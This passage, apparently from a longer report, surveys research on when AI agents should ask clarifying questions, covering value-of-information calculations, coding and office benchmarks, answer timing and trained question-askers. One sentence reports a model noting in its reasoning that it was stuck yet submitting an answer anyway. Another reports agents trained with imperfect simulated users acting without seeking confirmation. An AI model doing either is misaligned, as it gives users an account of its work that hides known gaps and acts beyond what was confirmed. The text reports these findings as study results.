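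Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in a shopping test and a household test, then checked whether five models asked about those tasks and not the others. The models were scored on F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards catching vague requests while penalising needless questions. Using two numbers instead of a single confidence score raised F1 by 0.28 on average. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.1 questioned roughly 10% of the vague requests and GLM-4.7 roughly 83%. Stronger models have since replaced both, so these rates may have changed, but a threshold for asking that suits one model may not suit another.

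Averaged over all the tests, the extra self-assessment slightly lowered task success, from 28.6% with the single score to 27.0% with two, apparently because the agents spent effort debating whether the request was vague. The threshold also stays the same whatever the stakes, so a missing shirt colour can trigger a question as easily as a missing delivery address. Separating the two kinds of doubt shows what a question could fix, but the agent still needs the value calculation to know whether fixing it is worthwhile.

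For some decisions, these estimates can be checked directly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gives an agent a planning problem with incomplete records and a simulated operator who has the missing facts. The problem has a mathematically best solution, so a solver can compute the regret for each fact, which is how much worse the decision is without it. A research report has no such solution, so any value assigned to a question about it is a judgment.

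### Whether the user can answer

The calculation also assumes that the user can give a good answer. In *A User Modeling Approach to Determining System Initiative in Mixed-Initiative AI Systems*, the decision to ask depends on whether the user has the knowledge, is willing to give it, and can understand the question. The product manager surely knows whether the report is for choosing a product, but may not know whether it should cover "agentic memory architectures", even if the answer would change half the pages.

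An "I don't know" does limited damage, because the agent can fall back on its guess. If the product manager gives a correct answer half the time and otherwise admits ignorance, asking yields 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 68 = 84 before its cost, the same as when they always answered but were wrong a fifth of the time. A question should therefore make it easy to say "I don't know." Menus that require a choice invite wrong answers, which are more harmful, since a user who doesn't know will pick something and the agent will treat it as a fact. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer wrongly or not know, but leave this out of their model for simplicity.

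Sometimes the user is the wrong person to ask. The product manager may be preparing the report for a head of strategy who cares about prices but has never said so. Without knowing this, the product manager would answer the agent's questions confidently, and the agent would have no reason to doubt the answers. The problem is more serious with permissions. If the agent needs to know how much it may spend, only someone with authority over the budget can settle the question. And if the missing fact is in a file the agent can read, it should look there first, because the user's attention is usually more valuable than the agent's reading time.

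### Preferences that form on seeing the options

A deeper objection to the formula is that it assumes the user already has a settled preference θ for the question to uncover, and they may not. Psychologists have long argued that people construct some of their preferences when they face a choice, partly from the options in front of them. The product manager might sincerely say "products only", then see a draft comparison and realise they can't interpret it without two pages on how the systems work.

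If that is right, a question at the start has two weaknesses. Its answer only loosely predicts what the user will eventually prefer, which the 80% case can represent. The question can also help create the preference it was meant to discover. If an agent offers "technical survey" and "product comparison", those look like the natural choices, and a user who would have liked a buying guide for small teams may never think of one. The formula cannot represent this second effect because it treats *U* as fixed.

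The usual reply is to give the user something concrete to react to. Kobalczyk and colleagues cite earlier work in which interactive exchanges often raised aspects of a task that nobody had anticipated, and took less effort than rewriting the original prompt. Options help most when they are few and differ in ways that matter. Listing every possible report would in theory be most informative, but the user would have to examine them all.

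A quick draft can be more useful than a question. Horvitz recommended that an uncertain system do less but do it correctly, and let the user refine the result. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at a likely week and let the user choose. For the product manager, the agent might draft a one-page sample comparing two products. Suppose we deduct 8 for the time to make and read the sample, and it raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 95%. The sample then yields 96 − 8 = 88, compared with 79 for the plain question.

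Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build the same idea into their calculation by counting a user's correction as information. When corrections take little time or effort, their agent often acts first and lets the user object. Suppose the product manager would notice a wrong report and get the right one after a correction that lowers the payoff by *k*. Acting first then yields 100 − 0.4*k*, which beats asking as long as *k* is below 12.5. A short chat reply easily meets that condition, but a half-hour report that the user has to wait for, read and send back probably doesn't, so the draft has to be short.

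This reply works well for preferences that a small sample can reveal, such as the audience, the level of detail or the kind of product. The agent still has influence, since someone who sees a draft may settle for a slightly improved version of it and never ask for something different. A draft made before the research also can't reveal a preference about something the research hasn't found yet. If the agent discovers halfway through that the leading product is about to close, the product manager may want an entirely different report, and the agent couldn't have learned this by asking a question at the start.

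## Tests with simulated users on coding and office tasks

The numbers in the product manager's calculation were invented, but researchers can measure the gain from asking if a program can check the result. They take a task with a complete request, remove some of the information, and run the same agent in three conditions. It gets the full request, the shortened request, or the shortened request plus a simulated user to ask. If *F*, *G* and *A* are the success rates in those three conditions, the gap loses *F* − *G*, asking wins back *A* − *G*, and

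share of the loss recovered = (*A* − *G*) / (*F* − *G*).

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) tested an agent on 250 software repairs. The agent solved 41.6% of them with the full description and 22.4% with a shortened one. It solved 35.6% with the shortened description when GPT-5 first asked a simulated user some questions on its behalf, which recovered 69% of the loss. Papers often report the result as a share of the full-description score instead, which would be 86% here. That measure makes asking questions look more effective, because an agent that asked nothing would already score 54%.

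How far success rates fall depends on how much information researchers remove from the instructions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026) reports that success on short programming problems in the ClarEval benchmark was 89% with clear instructions and 9% with ambiguous ones. That drop is not an estimate of how much ordinary vagueness lowers success.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

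*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) tested three skills separately: noticing that information is missing, asking a question that obtains it, and using the answer. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects, with tests that show whether a fix works. GPT-4o shortened each report to describe the general problem without the details needed to solve it, and also played the person who had filed the report.

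To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave them a random mix of full and shortened reports. With a neutral instruction that allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked nothing about 44% of the shortened reports. When the instruction stressed that success depended on having every detail, that share fell to 18%, and the model asked needlessly about only 3% of the full reports. Most other models did much worse. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any of the three instructions, and DeepSeek-V2 asked about fewer shortened reports as the instructions encouraged questions more strongly. The test counted only questions in the first three turns, so a model that noticed the gap later would have been scored as missing it.

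For the other two skills, the researchers required the models to ask questions. One shortened report concerned code that should pass documentation down from one part of a program to another, but failed for "properties", a Python feature. Llama 3.1 asked about known workarounds, which the simulated user had no information on. Claude Haiku 3.5 asked what exactly went wrong and learned that properties redefined without documentation did not inherit any. The two Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 asked 4.0 questions per task and Qwen 3 Coder asked 6.0, but both obtained about the same amount of information.

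Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked where the faulty files were, got an answer, and then searched for them anyway. It resolved 40% of the reports for which it got file locations and 48% of the others. This doesn't prove that the answers hurt its performance, since Qwen may have asked for locations more often on harder problems.

When required to ask questions, all six models did significantly better than with the shortened report alone, by up to 74% in relative terms, but significantly worse than with the full report. Claude Sonnet 4 had a much higher success rate than the older Sonnet 3.5 with the full report, but only a slightly higher one when both had to ask for the details (41.8% against 39.6%). Those rates were 61% of Sonnet 4's score with the full report and about 80% of Sonnet 3.5's.

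### Office work and the number of questions

Pu and colleagues applied the same design to longer and more varied work. Their 285 tasks with details removed come from TheAgentCompany, SWE-Bench Pro (difficult code repairs) and MCP-Atlas, where an agent must choose among many connected software tools. In their trials, some gaps made every attempt fail, some made the outcome vary, and some were harmless because the agent reliably filled them in. The researchers excluded cases where the deletion had produced a different valid task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34".

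The table shows their results on 100 shortened MCP-Atlas tasks. Success is pass@3, and the last two columns follow from the published figures.

| Model | Full request | Shortened | Shortened, with a user to ask | Questions per attempt | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.8 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.7 | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 1.7 | 55% |
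| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.8 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.5 | 43% |

The scores in the first column are perfect because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 could all solve when nothing was missing. They also chose the mix of harmful and harmless gaps. The comparison between models is more informative. GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions as either Claude model and recovered slightly less of its loss. Among attempts that included questions, a language model judge found fault with the questions in 97% of GPT-5.2's attempts and 63% of Opus 4.5's. The most common fault was packing several questions into one.

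Results on the other two benchmarks were less consistent. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and did not improve. On TheAgentCompany, no model gained more than about 7 points. Gains that small may be partly noise, since Gemini 3 Flash's partial-credit score on SWE-Bench Pro was 7 points higher in runs where it could ask questions, even though it never asked any.

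Pu and colleagues also varied how the agent's instructions described the user's availability. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions when the user was described as waiting to answer, and 124 when the user was described as a busy executive to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure. Its partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second. The 142 extra questions therefore added 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124. The value-of-information formula would predict roughly this pattern for an agent that drops its least useful questions first.

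The agent seemed to drop the right questions. It asked the waiting user about one question per attempt when the missing information would make the task fail, and asked the executive about one question in every five attempts when the gap was harmless. However, only the description of the user changed, and the agent had been told how disruptive an interruption would be, which real users rarely say.

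### A second agent that looks for gaps

If an agent struggles to notice that information is missing, a developer can give that job to a separate agent. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tests this on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified. One agent explores and edits the code, while another reviews the history of the work for signs of missing information. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent doing both jobs.

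In the paper's June revision, as summarised in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, the success rate was 54.8% with nobody to ask and 70.4% with the full report. The single agent therefore recovered about 41% of that 15.6-point gap, and the pair of agents recovered about 94%.

The pair was also selective, asking questions on 69% of the tasks. On the tasks where it asked nothing, it solved 76.9%, close to the 77.6% that an agent with no user solved, so it lost very little by not asking. By subtraction, success on the tasks it did ask about must have risen from about 44% to 66%. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, also reached 69.4% overall, but it was much more tiresome, asking questions on 87% of the tasks, with an average of 8.7 questions. Claude averaged 3.1 questions on the tasks where it asked any.

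The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, while the pair asked most of its questions in the early and middle stages. This timing may explain part of the difference, but the comparison can't separate the effect of better timing from that of better questions. Gulati and colleagues' timing experiment and *HiL Bench*, where the agent discovers gaps only as it works, provide more direct evidence about timing.

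### Help that did not clarify anything

A large gain from a simulated user doesn't always come from clarifying questions. Magentic-UI, a web agent from Microsoft, shows users its plan and lets them step in. On 162 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, reading files and some calculation, it scored 30.3% alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information. But it asked for help in only 10% of tasks, and about once in each of those.

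But GAIA's questions are complete as written. The simulated user's extra information was a human-written plan for solving each question, so the user knew how to do the task but had no unstated preference to discover.

The simulated user could help at three stages, by giving feedback on the plan before the work began, answering the agent when it got stuck, and supplying a final answer if the agent produced none. Even if every request for help had turned a failure into a success, those requests would account for only about 10 of the 21.6 points gained. The rest presumably came from feedback on the plan and from the simulated user's final answers, which the system relied on in 18% of tasks. The simulated user also revealed the answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered itself, despite instructions meant to prevent this.

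In a second version, the simulated user had no extra information but ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agent's GPT-4o. The agent scored 42.6% and asked for help in 4.3% of tasks. A more capable simulated user alone produced over half of the original gain. Magentic-UI's result is therefore decent evidence for letting an expert intervene but weak evidence for asking people what they want.

### Scores from newer models

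All the models named so far have newer successors, and two tests from October 2026 used models closer to the current ones. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 419 incomplete programming problems and 80 complete ones. With a simple prompt that let the model either ask questions or write code, GPT-5.5 asked only 15% of the questions that the benchmark lists as necessary, Grok 4.5 asked 16% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 32%. The models ran at low reasoning effort, which may have affected these figures. Of the questions GPT-5.5 did ask, 59% were on the list.

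Fang and colleagues also gave these models a reviewing agent like Edwards and Schuster's. GPT-5.5 then asked 20% of the necessary questions, but the share of its questions that were on the list fell to 34%. The near-complete recovery on SWE-bench Verified may therefore depend on the task and the model.

The paper's own method does better. For each candidate question, the model generates two plausible answers, writes three programs for each, and runs all six on the same inputs. It drops the question unless the two groups of programs behave differently, applying the value-of-information rule. With this check and filters for irrelevant or already answered questions, GPT-5.5 asked 37% of the necessary questions, and half of the questions it asked were on the list of necessary ones. The method suits code, but deep research reports can't be compared this way.

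*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger projects, using 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent first questions a simulated client, with no limit on length, and then builds the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra's software passed every test in 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5's in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1's in 60%.

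In a separate run from the same conversation, each agent answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5%, so it was still unsure or wrong about some requirements when it chose to stop questioning the client. Across nine models, those that scored higher on this test also built better software, with a correlation of 0.89. Stronger models would probably do better at both, so the correlation doesn't show how many failures began with a misunderstanding.

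### Why models ask too little

One common explanation is that developers train models on rewards for a single reply. A reply that asks a question contains no solution, so it looks worse than a confident guess, and its benefit appears only after the user answers. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) designed *CollabLLM* to correct this. During training, a simulated user continues the conversation from each candidate reply, and the reward depends on how the whole exchange turns out. The trained model performed tasks 18.5% better than the baselines on average, and in a study with 201 people it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. The tasks were conversations about documents, code and mathematics, much shorter than most of the work this section covers.

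Looking ahead takes much more computation when the task is long. *Asking What Matters* explains that rewarding questions by eventual success would mean running a coding agent for up to 30 steps for every set of questions the model tries. Its method instead rewards features of the questions themselves. A good question asks for something missing from the request, is specific to the problem, has an answer the user could plausibly give, and concerns a kind of information that tends to matter, such as an error message.

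They trained a small model, CLARITI, in this way. With its help, a coding agent solved 36.8% of the tasks after an average of 3.0 questions. The same agent solved 35.6% after an average of 5.1 questions when GPT-5 asked them. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% with no questions. They attribute the drop to clutter from useless questions, which fits Deng and colleagues' suspicion that extra conversation distracts agents. CLARITI only writes questions, though, and a separate agent does the coding, so this result doesn't show how to train a coding agent to stop and ask.

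Training with simulated users can make an agent less likely to seek confirmation before acting. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) reports that tool-using agents acted without confirmation after training with less ideal simulated users.

The other explanation is that the best-known benchmarks give agents nobody to ask. SWE-bench Verified excludes reports that human reviewers considered underspecified. Tuning an agent to score well on it gives the agent practice at searching and guessing but not at asking. Edwards and Schuster similarly describe current agents as "largely optimized for autonomous execution". This explanation also fits the finding in *Ambig-SWE* that models almost never asked unless the prompt raised the possibility. However, none of these tests compared models trained with and without someone to ask, so the explanation is plausible but nobody has tested it directly.

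### Artificial gaps and ideal users

*Ambig-SWE* compared its shortened reports with naturally vague ones and found that the natural ones contained more code, error messages and links. Using the shortened reports therefore probably makes the loss larger than it would usually be. On the other hand, the original reports are public, and a model may know enough to fill in what was deleted. In one case, Qwen 3 Coder correctly decided how software should interpret two-digit years by relying on what it remembered of technical standards, without exploring the code much.

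Deleting a detail may also make the gap easier to notice than replacing it with a vague phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues found that vague replacements could be especially hard for agents, which tended to make a confident assumption where an obvious gap might have prompted a question. Their published tasks use only deletion. People who write vague requests surely use many phrases like "the file", so agents may overlook more gaps in practice than these tests suggest.

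The simulated users are also better informed and more patient than most clients. In *Ambig-SWE*, the simulated user knows which files need changing, which someone reporting a bug often wouldn't. In *SWE-Clar*, another model checks every reply for accuracy and completeness before the agent sees it. The simulated client there knows all the requirements from the start, but the real clients didn't always state theirs early. In the Upwork conversations where requirements came out after the initial request, on average 69% of those requirements came out in the first quarter of the recorded period and the rest later.

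*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) measured how closely simulated users match particular real ones. Given 89 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, several simulators wrote the user's next message. A language model then rated how similar these messages were to what the person actually wrote, on a scale of 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 53, and it scored 45 over three consecutive messages.

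A basic simulator that received only a list of the user's goals tended to state them all in its first few messages. In 77.5% of replayed sessions, it asked for something before the real user had. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in their customer-service tests.

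## Whether to ask at the start or during the work

Edwards and Schuster's comparison of one agent with two could not separate the timing of questions from their quality. Gulati and colleagues isolated timing by not letting the agent ask questions. From Pu and colleagues' collection, they took 84 tasks with details removed, then supplied the missing detail in a user message partway through the work. In one task, the message says that the result should be a CSV file, a plain-text format for tables.

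The message arrived 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of the way through the task, measured against the number of actions the same model had needed with the full request. In two other conditions, the agent either had the full request from the start or never learned the missing detail. With three attempts per condition and three or four models per task, the experiment took 6,048 runs.

### How an answer loses value

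Gulati and colleagues start from the value of information and add a term for work already done. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions by time *t* that depend on the missing detail. Then

VoI(*t*) ≤ VoI(0) · (1 − *C*(*t*)).

In the product manager's case, knowing at the start which report to write was worth 32. If half of the agent's work already depends on the wrong reading, the answer is worth at most 16. If the burden of a question on the user is 5, asking can't be worthwhile once that share of the work, *C*, passes about 84%. If the burden has risen to 15 because the user has turned to other work, the limit falls to about 53%.

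The model predicts that the value of an answer declines differently over the course of the work depending on what information is missing. A goal shapes nearly every action, so an answer about the goal should lose its value quickly. Answers about inputs should lose value more gradually, because only some steps use a given data source and the agent may find the right one by searching. The agent may not notice a constraint until it has broken it, and repairing the damage could then cancel most of the benefit of an answer.

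The inequality assumes that the agent can't undo what it has done. That is true of a sent email, but an agent can usually rewrite a paragraph or a function. Gulati and colleagues also define *C* as a share of the actions taken so far, so if the first action depends on the goal, *C* is already 100% and, in their model, an answer about the goal is worthless from then on. The model makes more sense if *C* is a share of all the actions the task requires.

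### What happened when the answer came late

The table gives pass@3 for the two benchmarks where timing made a visible difference. Brackets show the number of task-model pairs each row covers.

| Missing detail | Full request | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| MCP-Atlas, input (28) | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
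| SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) | 81% | 81% | 74% | 74% | 74% | 68% | 56% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

The first row is the strongest evidence for asking early. An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did about as well as one that had known it from the start, but by 70% the information no longer helped. In the task that called for CSV, every model produced JSON unless told otherwise. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to throw away three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

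These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, though, so "10%" nearly always means after the first action, and the result roughly compares asking at the start with asking later. The samples are also small. The drop from 78% to 50% is from 14 successful pairs to 9.

The benefit of answers about inputs declines more slowly in raw points, as the model predicted, but it was smaller to begin with. An answer given 30% of the way through the work kept only about an eighth of its full benefit if it was about an input, and a quarter if it was about a goal. MCP-Atlas therefore gives weak support to Gulati and colleagues' advice that questions about inputs can wait until roughly the midpoint. The advice looks better supported on SWE-Bench Pro, but late answers about goals retained their benefit just as well there.

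The table contradicts the stronger claim in the paper's abstract, that any answer arriving after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. On SWE-Bench Pro, constraint information that arrived at 90% still raised success from 56% to 68%, and late answers about goals and inputs also helped. On MCP-Atlas, only input information at 90% did clearly worse than no answer, by the equivalent of about two pairs. The paper's results section states that earlier is always better and that there is no sharp cutoff, which fits the data much better.

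A late answer can make the work worse. In one task, agents had to produce a budget report, and some were told halfway through that all figures should be in thousands. Those that rescaled their finished tables sometimes introduced rounding errors, and scored lower than agents that were never told the rule.

It isn't certain why timing matters so much less in code repair than in MCP-Atlas. One possible reason is that an agent can edit code it has already written, which the model's assumption rules out. Part of the difference is an artefact, because some of the repairs took a single action with the full request, so all five messages arrived at the same moment, which flattens the curve. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with the full request that timing could make almost no difference.

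A separate experiment on web browsing also found that late information helps. Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, gave agents 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a map and a forum, and had the user add an essential detail 60% of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13% of tasks without the detail and 55% with it. Across six models, the late addition turned 27 to 70 failures into successes and 1 to 5 successes into failures. Most of the recovery came within ten actions. These figures compare a late answer with none, so they don't show how much the delay reduced success, but they are evidence against the idea that a late answer is worse than none.

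Even if the agent still succeeds after a late answer, some of its earlier work may be wasted. Gulati and colleagues counted the actions agents took before the answer arrived that did not appear in runs with the full request. On SWE-Bench Pro, the count rose from 0.7 when the answer came 10% of the way through the run to 10.4 when it came at 90%. They treat the count as an upper limit on wasted work, since an agent that searches a database for the right table may learn something useful.

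All these curves come from models of the GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generation. In October 2026, the best scores on Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* were 88.1% on MCP-Atlas and 99.4% on a newer version of SWE-Bench Pro. A stronger agent can probably redo its work more reliably after a late correction, which would flatten the curves, but it may also finish before the correction arrives.

### When agents chose the moment themselves

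In another 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, Gulati and colleagues let three models decide when to ask. The researchers warned the models in the prompt that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Sonnet 4.5 at 50%.

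That is far too late for a question about the goal, judging by the MCP-Atlas curve. But the sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of messages about the goal had shown no reliable effect. The curve also comes from much shorter tasks, so it is weak evidence that the models asked at the wrong time. Asking earlier was not associated with better results either. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Sonnet 4.5 in 11%, though this difference may be due more to the models' ability to do office work than to their questions.

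Gulati and colleagues also argue that the effects of timing depend on the task, not the model, because different models' scores rise and fall together across the same tasks. But the scores would also do this if some tasks were hard for every model, and they agree most on TheAgentCompany, the benchmark where timing has the weakest effect.

### Gaps that appear only after exploration

Asking at the start works only if the agent can already tell what is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks in which the agent usually can't. Half are code repairs, and half require writing a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. Each task has three to five gaps, called blockers.

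One request asks for schools that are "overcrowded", a word that neither the request nor the database defines. Another asks for an "overall" rating and looks complete until the agent opens the database and finds seven columns with similar labels. Some blockers are contradictions, such as a request about northern California that names schools in the south. Every blocker has one correct answer that the agent can't find or guess, and the agent must resolve all of them to pass.

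The agent can put questions to a simulated user, which gives the stored answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. To penalise needless questions, Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the questions resolve. Their score, Ask-F1, is

Ask-F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

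An agent that finds four of five blockers by asking 50 questions has a recall of 80% but a precision of only 8%, so its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) is 14.5%.

Given all the answers in advance, four models reached a pass@3 of 86–91% on the database tasks and 67–85% on the code repairs. When they had to ask for the answers, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.3% on the database tasks and 9.4% on the code repairs. A follow-up by the same team in May 2026 gave overall figures of 80–90% with full information and around 30% at best without it.

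Much of that fall comes from the rule that one missed blocker fails the task. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the blockers in the database tasks. If a task has four blockers and the agent resolves each independently at that rate, it resolves all four in 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. That is close to the 39.3% it scored. An agent can therefore ask about most of what it needs and still score poorly. The standard is often looser in real work, since a report with one wrong assumption may still be useful.

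Newer models have exceeded the 30% figure. On 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. The ranking doesn't label its score, but the values fit pass@3 over all 300 tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 38.3% in the ranking but averaged about 24% across its two results in the paper, so some of the rise probably reflects a change in the test or in how Scale runs it. Even so, the best agents now find and resolve every blocker in most tasks within three attempts.

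### Why the agents failed

The earlier failures differed between models. Trinh and colleagues found that OpenAI's models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing any gap in what they knew, so having someone to ask changed little. Opus 4.6 often noticed the gap. In 45% of the database failures that the researchers attributed to poor alignment with the task, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

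The follow-up, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), moved the tasks into coding agents that people actually use, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Both have a built-in tool for asking the user questions but seldom used it. Trinh and colleagues partly blame the software around the model, which sometimes discourages or prevents questions after planning, once implementation has begun. The agent may therefore not ask about missing information that it discovers only during the work.

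Stronger instructions helped Codex more than Claude Code. After the researchers added guidance on when to ask and a second question tool, Codex's pass@3 rose from 7% to 53%, while Claude Code's rose from 3% to 15%. Warnings that the agent would fail if it didn't ask raised Codex's questions per attempt from 0.5 to 4.7, but added only 0.9 per attempt for Claude Code, which tended to infer the answer from existing code. Claude Code did better when the instructions forbade such inferences, but that rule would be frustrating in ordinary use because the existing code often does contain the answer.

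When a model asked questions also depended on the software running it. In SWE-agent, a research framework for coding agents, OpenAI's models asked early and Claude models explored first. In Codex, GPT-5.5 explored more before it asked. Developers can therefore change when a model asks without training a new one, although training works too. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a blocker and penalised it for each that did not. Its questions and success rate improved, and training on database tasks also improved its questions about code.

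### What a single opening round can catch

The most direct evidence against asking everything at the start comes from a small test within HiL-Bench. Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the text of the database tasks and let it ask questions, but removed its access to the database and the business documents. The share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements were often in the request.

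That is strong evidence against asking before the agent has read anything, but it doesn't show that questions must continue throughout the work. The test took away all of the agent's tools, so it can't separate the effect of exploring from the effect of building. On a database task, an agent could in principle inspect every table and definition, ask all its questions at once, and only then write the final query, since reading tables doesn't commit it to anything. This is harder in code repair, where the agent discovers some gaps only when it tries to write the function.

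The two sides are therefore less opposed than they look. Gulati and colleagues measure time by counting actions, and in their model an answer loses value only when the agent has already taken actions that depend on it. Ten minutes of reading that the agent would need to do under any interpretation leaves *C* at zero. Their results favour asking before the agent commits to an approach, and HiL-Bench favours asking after it has looked at the material. One round of questions after the reading and before that commitment would satisfy both, provided that the reading takes little time and doesn't depend on the goal.

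Li and colleagues designed SWE-Clar in roughly this way, since the agent can inspect the client's files while it is still asking questions. They end the conversation before the building starts because clients who commission large projects can't be expected to keep answering for weeks. They also note that most requirements came out early in the real Upwork conversations, but acknowledge that the timestamps don't show when the freelancers started building. Some of those early answers may have been responses to a first version.

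The main experiments don't test the same agent on the same tasks both with one round of questions after reading and with questions allowed throughout. Until someone runs that comparison, which would settle when to ask, the best guide is where the missing information is. The product manager already knew about their preference for closed-source products, so an agent could ask about it before opening any pages. But it could not yet ask which of two conflicting price lists to trust, because it would not know there were two. OpenAI's clarifying model and Qwen's research model ask before they search, so they will mostly miss gaps like this one.

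## Tests of clarifying questions before deep research

The clarifying steps from OpenAI and Qwen have to identify what the user left out using only the request. In February 2026, Luo and colleagues, at Alibaba and Sun Yat-sen University, measured how well the two steps do this and trained a small model to do it better. Since no program can mark a research report right or wrong, researchers grade reports against a rubric, compare them with a reference report, or use search questions that have one short answer. The choice of method affects how useful clarifying questions appear to be.

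### How IntentRL hides what the user wants

Luo and colleagues started from DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 detailed research tasks with scoring rubrics, and used 50 for training and 50 for testing. GPT-4.1 cut each request down to its main topic and listed what it had removed. In one original request, the user asks for a comparison of the world's ten strongest insurance companies on financing, credibility, growth and other measures, and for the two or three likely to rank highest in assets. In the vague version, the user asks only for information on the ten companies. The comparison and the pick become "shallow" intents, which the user still has but no longer states.

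The "deep" intents come from the rubric, which may give a report credit for covering market structure or emerging trends even if the original request mentioned neither. GPT-4.1 rewrites a rubric item as something the user wants if the item depends on the user's preferred focus and a search could not settle it. The simulated user has both lists.

To get enough training conversations from 50 tasks, the researchers turned the intents into linked multiple-choice questions. In a task about companies' involvement in AI, for example, a user who cares about the firms' external activities next chooses between investments and products, while one who cares about internal matters chooses between strategy and staff development. The different paths produced 371 conversations with 2,347 turns.

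The model they trained, Qwen2.5-7B, is small. For each question it earned

reward = 2 · (similarity to the closest target intent) + format score,

where the target intents are those the user could reveal at that point. The format score is 1 for a single question, 0.5 for two at once and 0 for more. In the first stage, the model learned only from the scripted conversations. It then asked good opening questions but later drifted off topic and repeated itself, even after the user objected. For the second stage, the researchers let it talk to the simulated user and added those conversations to the training data. A penalty replaced the similarity reward whenever a question was repetitive, irrelevant or a mere restatement of the request.

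In the test, the trained model asks questions for nine rounds. A larger model then condenses the conversation into one detailed request and passes it to a commercial research agent. The research agent needs no changes, so the same questions work with any other research agent.

### Results with four research agents

The table shows overall report scores on the 50 test tasks, all starting from the vague requests.

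| Research agent | No questions | Built-in questions | IntentRL's questions | Gain from IntentRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 36.62 | 40.26 | 44.86 | 8.24 |
| Gemini | 39.41 | Not tested | 45.27 | 5.86 |
| Qwen | 39.39 | 40.72 | 43.65 | 4.26 |
| Tavily | 39.42 | Not tested | 42.14 | 2.72 |

The reports improved mainly in comprehensiveness, insight and how well they followed instructions. Readability changed much less, as one would expect if the answers mostly specified what the agent should cover.

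A longer request alone did little to improve the reports. When the researchers trained a version without the branching conversations, under 6% of its questions matched an intent. After nine rounds of these questions, Qwen's reports scored 39.61, compared with 39.39 with no questions.

Luo and colleagues conclude that stronger research agents benefit more from clarification, but their results only weakly support this. OpenAI's agent scored lowest without clarifying questions and gained the most from them. The other three agents started within 0.03 points of each other but gained very different amounts.

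Questions also helped much less with the original, detailed requests, where IntentRL raised the score only from 45.21 to 46.76. The starting score of 45.21 is about as high as any agent got from a vague request after nine rounds of questions. The paper doesn't name the agent that produced this score, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a user who writes a careful request may do as well as one who answers nine questions.

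### How well the built-in questions did

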